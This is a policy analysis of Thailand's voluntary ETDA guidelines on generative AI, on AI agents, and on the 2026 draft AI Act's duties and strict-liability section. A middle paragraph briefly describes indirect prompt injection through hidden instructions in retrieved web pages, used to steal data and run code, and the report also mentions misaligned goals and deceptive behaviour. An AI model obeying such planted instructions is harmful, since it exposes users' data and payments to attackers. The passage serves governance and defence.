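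A customizer uses RAG or fine-tuning to adapt a model that another company has trained. ETDA's example of RAG is a customer service chatbot that draws on product information and frequently asked questions. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a large specialised dataset. RAG leaves the model unchanged, so if a price changes, the company replaces a document, whereas a fine-tuned model may need more training. In both cases the company is responsible for the quality of the data it adds and for any personal details in it.

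A maker trains a foundation model, the general model on which applications run, from scratch. This first, large-scale stage of training is called pre-training. In ETDA's example, a fund management company develops a model specialising in finance and Thai to recommend financial products to customers. A maker needs enough money, equipment and skilled staff, and is directly exposed to the risks in the training data, with no supplier in between.

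ETDA tells each type which technology to understand but does not give it a separate list of duties. Adopters should understand finished applications. Customizers should also understand foundation models and development platforms. Makers should understand infrastructure, models and platforms. The makers' list omits applications, which is odd because the fund company's customers would presumably use the model through one.

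An organisation can easily change type. A company that buys a ready-made staff chatbot is an adopter, but it becomes a customizer if it follows ETDA's advice and connects the chatbot to its personnel files through RAG. It is then at fault for an out-of-date benefits policy or a careless access setting. The company should reassess the risks at that point, even though employees may see the same chat window as before.

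### Changes to structure, strategy and operation

ETDA adds to each component of the earlier framework. Under the structure component, the organisation writes a policy on generative AI and requires users to check outputs before using them and to report errors to their supervisor. Staff also learn skills that suit their jobs, such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or prompt engineering (writing and refining instructions to get better results).

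Under strategy, the organisation decides what it wants the AI to do, then chooses between a ready-made product, RAG, fine-tuning and pre-training. It assesses the risks, reduces them to a level it accepts, and sets the level of human involvement. Under operation, it prepares good, up-to-date data, builds in safeguards, tests the system and its outputs, and continues testing while people use it.

The duty to check outputs is the most practical of these additions, but ETDA doesn't explain how thorough the check should be. A marketing officer can compare an advertisement with the bank's official terms in a few minutes. But a manager who asks for a summary of a 200-page report has to read the whole report to check the summary fully, so it saves her no time. Organisations will have to decide which outputs need a full check and which need only a quick look.

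Organisations are also free not to check at all, because ETDA's disclaimer makes this duty non-binding, like the rest of the guideline. In the Thai text, ETDA writes that organisations "can" add to their structure but "need to" add to their strategy and operation, but even "need to" creates no legal duty. A bank customer misled by an AI-written advertisement would have to base a complaint on some other law.

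The disclaimer suits such a general text. GovInsider reported that ETDA has proposed making AI governance guidelines mandatory for state agencies. If the proposal covers the generative AI guideline, someone will have to define what counts as checking an output.

### AI agents

The guideline covers tools that produce content when prompted. These tools were already changing in 2024. ETDA lists out-of-date training data as a limit of generative AI, but notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Bing had started to include information from the internet.

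AI agents go further because they can take actions, adapt to new information and work with other agents and systems to complete tasks for people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026). The law firm was writing about a draft framework for agents that Singapore's media and technology authority released on 22 January 2026, fifteen months after the Thai guideline.

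Much of ETDA's advice still applies to an agent, including the advice on access rights, testing and clear responsibility. The duty to check outputs before use fits less well. If the staff chatbot could also change the bank account that receives an employee's salary, the money might go to the wrong account before anyone read the chatbot's message confirming the change. The organisation would have to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. The three levels of human involvement in the executives' guideline could help, provided the organisation applied them to each action rather than to the agent as a whole.

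Agents also make some of the twelve risks more serious. ETDA mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker uses instructions to manipulate a model, as a cause of AI malfunction. NIST describes an indirect form, in which the attacker hides the instructions in material the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page. Researchers have used this form to steal private data and run malicious code. An attacker can do much more with an agent that reads email and can make payments than with a chatbot that only writes replies.

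Adopting NIST's final list would not have solved this, because NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST also dropped the draft's references to misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour, which matter more once a system can act. ETDA worked from the older draft and kept the reference to mismatched goals, so it is slightly better prepared on this point.

Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency has since covered part of the security problem. Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI Alert* summarises the agency's AI security guideline of 1 October 2025, which deals with prompt injection, corrupted training data and model theft, and recommends security measures for each stage of a system's life. An organisation could use the guideline to protect an agent from attackers, but it would still have to decide what the agent may do in normal operation.

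## How are the voluntary guidelines meant to fit with the planned AI law?

ETDA intends to keep its guidelines and add a law alongside them. *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reported in June 2025 that ETDA's adviser Sak Segkhoonthod said Thailand had relied on soft law so far and now needed a statute to deal efficiently with the technology's effects. In what seems to be an earlier interview, he told MLex, a regulatory news service, that a law was probably four or five years away. He said Thailand had been close to adopting one but changed its plans because of tools such as ChatGPT.

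ETDA divides AI governance into four tiers, which The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* lists in full:

1. Thailand works with other countries and follows UNESCO's principles.
2. Sector regulators oversee AI in their own industries.
3. Organisations put governance into practice with guidelines and tools.
4. Individuals learn about AI.

Both ETDA guidelines belong with the tools for organisations, the level at which Sak planned up to 50 guidelines, tools and checklists. The law would give powers to regulators and duties to organisations rather than form a tier of its own. A handbook could then help a hospital or bank carry out those duties.

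Voluntary guidelines can't do everything ETDA wants. They can't change the Transport Ministry's rules, for example, which don't provide for self-driving vehicles. They also have little effect on organisations that ignore them. Few AI users in ETDA's 2024 survey had set up even a feedback system, which costs little. A binding rule would also protect careful firms from competitors that save money by skipping the checks. Some in the industry agree, including Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, who runs the cloud company SIAM.AI Cloud and supports a law to prevent misuse and enforce responsible practice.

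### From two drafts to one bill

Tilleke & Gibbins' *Comprehensive Policy* (2026), a law firm's overview, traces the law to two drafts that had public hearings in 2022 and 2023. The office of the national digital committee drafted a royal decree, modelled on the EU's AI Act, for businesses that use AI. ETDA drafted an act to promote innovation, with provisions on data sharing, standards and sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology). Work then paused for about two years. ETDA decided to update the drafts to suit Thailand and combine them.

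In May 2025, under Prasert, ETDA published an outline of the combined law, the 2025 draft principles. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), the statute would leave sector regulators or a central agency to list high-risk systems later. AIGC would oversee the law's implementation, so the centre that writes voluntary guidance would also help enforce binding rules.

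The draft principles also gave voluntary frameworks some legal weight. Providers of high-risk AI would need a risk management system, such as NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A provider that fell short of the standard would not automatically break the law, but could be liable if the shortfall caused harm. ETDA already recommends NIST's framework to executives, so a company that had followed this advice would have had evidence to present in court.

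Eighty organisations, including Google and Microsoft, commented on the principles. The Thaiger reports general support for the balance between banning harmful uses and promoting innovation, but also doubts about whether sector regulators were ready to supervise AI. ETDA hoped to reach the cabinet by the end of July 2025. Prasert left office that September, and in March 2026 Tilleke & Gibbins still described the bill as a future step.

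ETDA released the full bill, the 2026 draft AI Act, in July 2026 under the next minister, Chaichanok Chidchob. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the release to 2 July, while Baker McKenzie (2026) gives 9 July. Digital Policy Alert lists 9 July as the start of the consultation, so the text may have appeared a week before the consultation opened. The consultation closed on 14 August.

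The bill is much more specific than the principles. It would ban subliminal manipulation and AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale. Royal decrees would designate high-risk systems and could require registration or a licence for some others. Fines would run from 1 million to 5 million baht, and the regulator could ask a court to suspend a service. The bill would exempt private use at home and research before a product's release.

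It is less clear who would be in charge. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) finds no clearly designated single regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closes consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reports that an existing committee would become the authority, but Tilleke & Gibbins say the national AI planning committee has yet to be set up.

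AIGC is becoming the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC). Tech for Good Institute's *Rules in Action* dates the first announcement to June 2025, at UNESCO's forum in Bangkok. ETDA plans to add impact assessment tools, risk testing and staff development in 2027, according to Spring News (2026), a Thai news site. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) lists the centre's four tasks as writing guidance and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training people, and advising organisations. The list doesn't include enforcement, which may be for the best because companies will probably describe their problems more frankly to an adviser than to an inspector.

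ETDA also wants the centre to become a UNESCO Category 2 centre, which would work under UNESCO's auspices without being part of it. According to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026*, that process is expected to continue until early 2028.

The bill had probably not reached cabinet approval by late October. ETDA first has to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text. On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills that it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) lists all five bills then with the Council of State, which examines bills after the cabinet approves them in principle, and the AI bill is not among them. The article names only some of the 32 bills already in parliament, but an AI bill is very unlikely to have got that far in two months. On 18 November, Post Today still described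 ETDA as pushing a draft. Rajah & Tann Asia estimated that the law would take six to 24 months to come into force, so organisations may have only the voluntary guidelines and existing law to go by for much of 2027, or longer.

### How guidance could become binding

The most direct way for the voluntary guidelines to feed into the planned law is through official guidelines for high-risk AI. Under the bill, providers must make such systems transparent, fair, fit for purpose and subject to meaningful human control. The regulator may then issue guidelines on 13 areas, of which Tilleke & Gibbins name six: risk management, bias prevention, cybersecurity, human oversight, transparency and complaint handling. ETDA's two handbooks already touch on all six, so the regulator could start from them. Its guidelines would have to be more exact, though, because it could order a company to correct insufficient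 measures, and an inspector would find it hard to check whether a company had followed advice to "keep monitoring" a system.

The government could use investment promotion to reward companies that follow self-regulatory good practice, by making compliance a criterion for support. Thailand already attaches conditions to its support for data centres. Tilleke & Gibbins report that data centre owners must submit and carry out plans to develop Thai staff and suppliers before they benefit from a corporate tax exemption. An AI company might similarly have to show that it has a governance council and a risk assessment. ETDA's guidelines are a natural choice for defining "good practice", but this has not been settled. Companies might also set up a council to qualify and then rarely convene it.

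Sector regulators have moved faster than legislators. The Bank of Thailand issued guidelines for banks and payment companies on 12 September 2025. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025), these firms should set a risk appetite, match human oversight to the risk, tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them contact staff. Much of this resembles ETDA's advice to executives, but for banks it comes from their own supervisor. The insurance regulator also issued guidelines in 2025, and the data protection committee released a draft in February 2026. Some of these texts aren't legally binding either, but according to Tilleke & Gibbins, the regulators expect firms to comply.

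One example of how this works is the revised handbook that SEC Thailand, the securities regulator, published in August 2026, building on a framework from December 2023. It includes a sample incident report and sample questions to prepare a firm for talks with its supervisor. It divides organisations into developers, customizers and users, much as ETDA divides them into makers, customizers and adopters. The regulator warns that a firm may be liable under present or future law if it pays too little attention to AI risks.

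It is uncertain how such sector rules would fit with the Act. The earlier draft decree exempted AI regulated by the central bank or the securities regulator if their rules were at least as strict, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation*. Under the 2026 bill, a royal decree can designate a system as high-risk if it affects national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities, and the sector's regulator thinks it necessary. Banking is not on that list, so a bank's loan model might not be subject to the high-risk duties and might remain under the Bank of Thailand's guidelines alone.

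That would be odd. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wants a narrower law. Yet even it considers credit decisions suitable for the high-risk category, along with decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing (BSA, 2026).

State agencies may face binding rules before anyone else. In June 2026, ETDA's director, Chaichana Mitrpant, said that a voluntary guideline would become "a mandatory framework for all state agencies using AI" once approved, according to GovInsider. His reported remarks do not identify the guideline. Bangkok Post's *Thailand in drive to promote AI ethics* describes an earlier plan to seek cabinet approval for an AI governance framework for public agencies. This may be the same document, but that is only a guess. If it is, it is probably separate from the executives' guideline and the generative AI guideline. Chaichana's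 remarks suggest that the Bangkok Post was premature in reporting that agencies would have to follow ETDA's standards from 2025.

The cabinet can instruct its own agencies without waiting for parliament, and this would also affect private companies. For example, a public hospital that had to assess its AI would need information from the company that sold it. The bill would go further by letting a national committee prescribe contract terms for companies that supply AI to state agencies or critical infrastructure. These terms could cover risk management, security and what happens when the contract ends. BSA objects that the prescribed clauses would automatically become part of a contract, even if the supplier did not know of them during negotiations. It points out that the EU's model clauses for public buyers are optional.

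### What a firm that follows the guidelines would still lack

A firm that follows both guidelines would have much of the necessary structure in place, but it would be accountable mostly to itself. The bill would also require it to satisfy the authorities.

| Subject | 2026 draft AI Act | ETDA's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Deployers of high-risk AI assign capable people to oversee it | The organisation chooses a level of human involvement to suit the risk |
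| Risk management | Deployers of high-risk AI run a risk management system and follow the provider's instructions | The council keeps risk within the organisation's own risk appetite |
| User notices | Transparency duties cover chatbots and other generative AI | The organisation tells users when they are dealing with AI |
| Complaints | The regulator may issue guidelines for high-risk AI; platforms provide reporting channels | The organisation gives users a way to report problems |
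| Logs | Deployers of high-risk AI keep them for at least six months | The ethics principles call for operators to be able to trace past activity |
| Incident reports | Deployers of high-risk AI notify the authorities of unforeseen risks | Staff report errors to their supervisor |
| Content labels | Developers embed machine-readable marks in AI images, audio and video | Labels are not among the nine measures for generative AI |

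A royal decree could designate systems in health, among other fields, as high-risk. That could include the software the provincial hospital uses to look for tuberculosis on X-rays. The hospital already has a committee, a doctor who makes the decision, notices for patients and a telephone number for complaints. But its doctors record only the cases in which they disagree with the software, and under a high-risk designation the hospital would need to keep full operational logs for six months. If a new X-ray machine unexpectedly made the software miss more cases, the hospital would also have to notify the authorities, whereas now it could simply retrain the software.

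The hospital would also lose some of its freedom to set its risk appetite, because a regulator that can correct insufficient measures could disagree with the hospital's limit on false alarms.

Other duties in the planned law have no real counterpart in the guidelines. A foreign company that provides high-risk AI would need a coordinator in Thailand. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content about certain subjects, including elections and the properties of food or drugs, would have to disclose that AI made it. A pharmacy chain that followed ETDA's advice and had a pharmacist check every word of an AI-written advertisement would still need to include the disclosure.

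Firms might not have long to fill these gaps. The rules on risk and supervision would take effect 180 days after the Act's publication, but the decrees and standards that explain them would come separately. BSA worries that the 180 days could run out before a company knows whether its system is high-risk. It asks for 12 to 18 months from the publication of the detailed rules, which seems reasonable for duties that depend on those details. Small firms may also need other help. In 2025, Touchapon Kraisingkorn of the Thai technology company Amity said they should have their own tier of compliance duties, The Thaiger reported. He also suggested starting content labels as a voluntary programme.

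### Should following a framework protect a firm?

Section 62 of the bill would make those involved jointly and strictly liable for damage, meaning they would be liable even if nobody was negligent or meant any harm. Tilleke & Gibbins list three defences: force majeure, the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. BSA count only two, and neither organisation lists following a voluntary guideline as a defence.

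BSA wants to remove the section and leave compensation to Thailand's existing civil law, under which liability depends on fault. If the section stays, BSA wants each company to be liable only for what it controls. For example, a cloud company cannot see how a bank's staff use its model, so it shouldn't have to pay for their mistakes. BSA also asks for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for organisations whose risk management follows a recognised framework such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001. This would give companies a concrete reason to adopt one, an incentive that ETDA's guidelines have lacked.

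BSA seems to overstate part of its case when it argues that the section exposes every AI system to the same unlimited liability, whatever its risk. By BSA's own account, liability arises from violations of the Act, and many of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a shop with a simple chatbot would have fewer duties to violate.

There is also a good argument for strict liability. A patient whose tuberculosis the software missed cannot inspect the model, and may never prove that the hospital or the developer was careless. A full safe harbour would leave that patient to bear the loss whenever the company had followed the right framework. These frameworks mainly concern how an organisation manages AI, so a company could follow one conscientiously and still sell software that misses too many cases.

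As a fallback, BSA proposes that courts and regulators treat such a programme as evidence of due care. This more modest proposal is close to ETDA's own position in the 2025 draft principles. The patient would still have a claim, but the evidence would help the company in a civil case only if liability depended on fault, so Parliament would also have to rewrite Section 62. Otherwise, evidence of care might at most persuade a regulator to reduce a fine.

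Neither version would necessarily help a company that had relied on ETDA's guidance. BSA's proposal covers internationally recognised frameworks, and standards or certification under the Act. A multinational with an ISO/IEC 42001 programme would qualify, but a small Thai firm that had followed ETDA's free handbook might not, unless the authorities recognised the handbook as one of the Act's standards.
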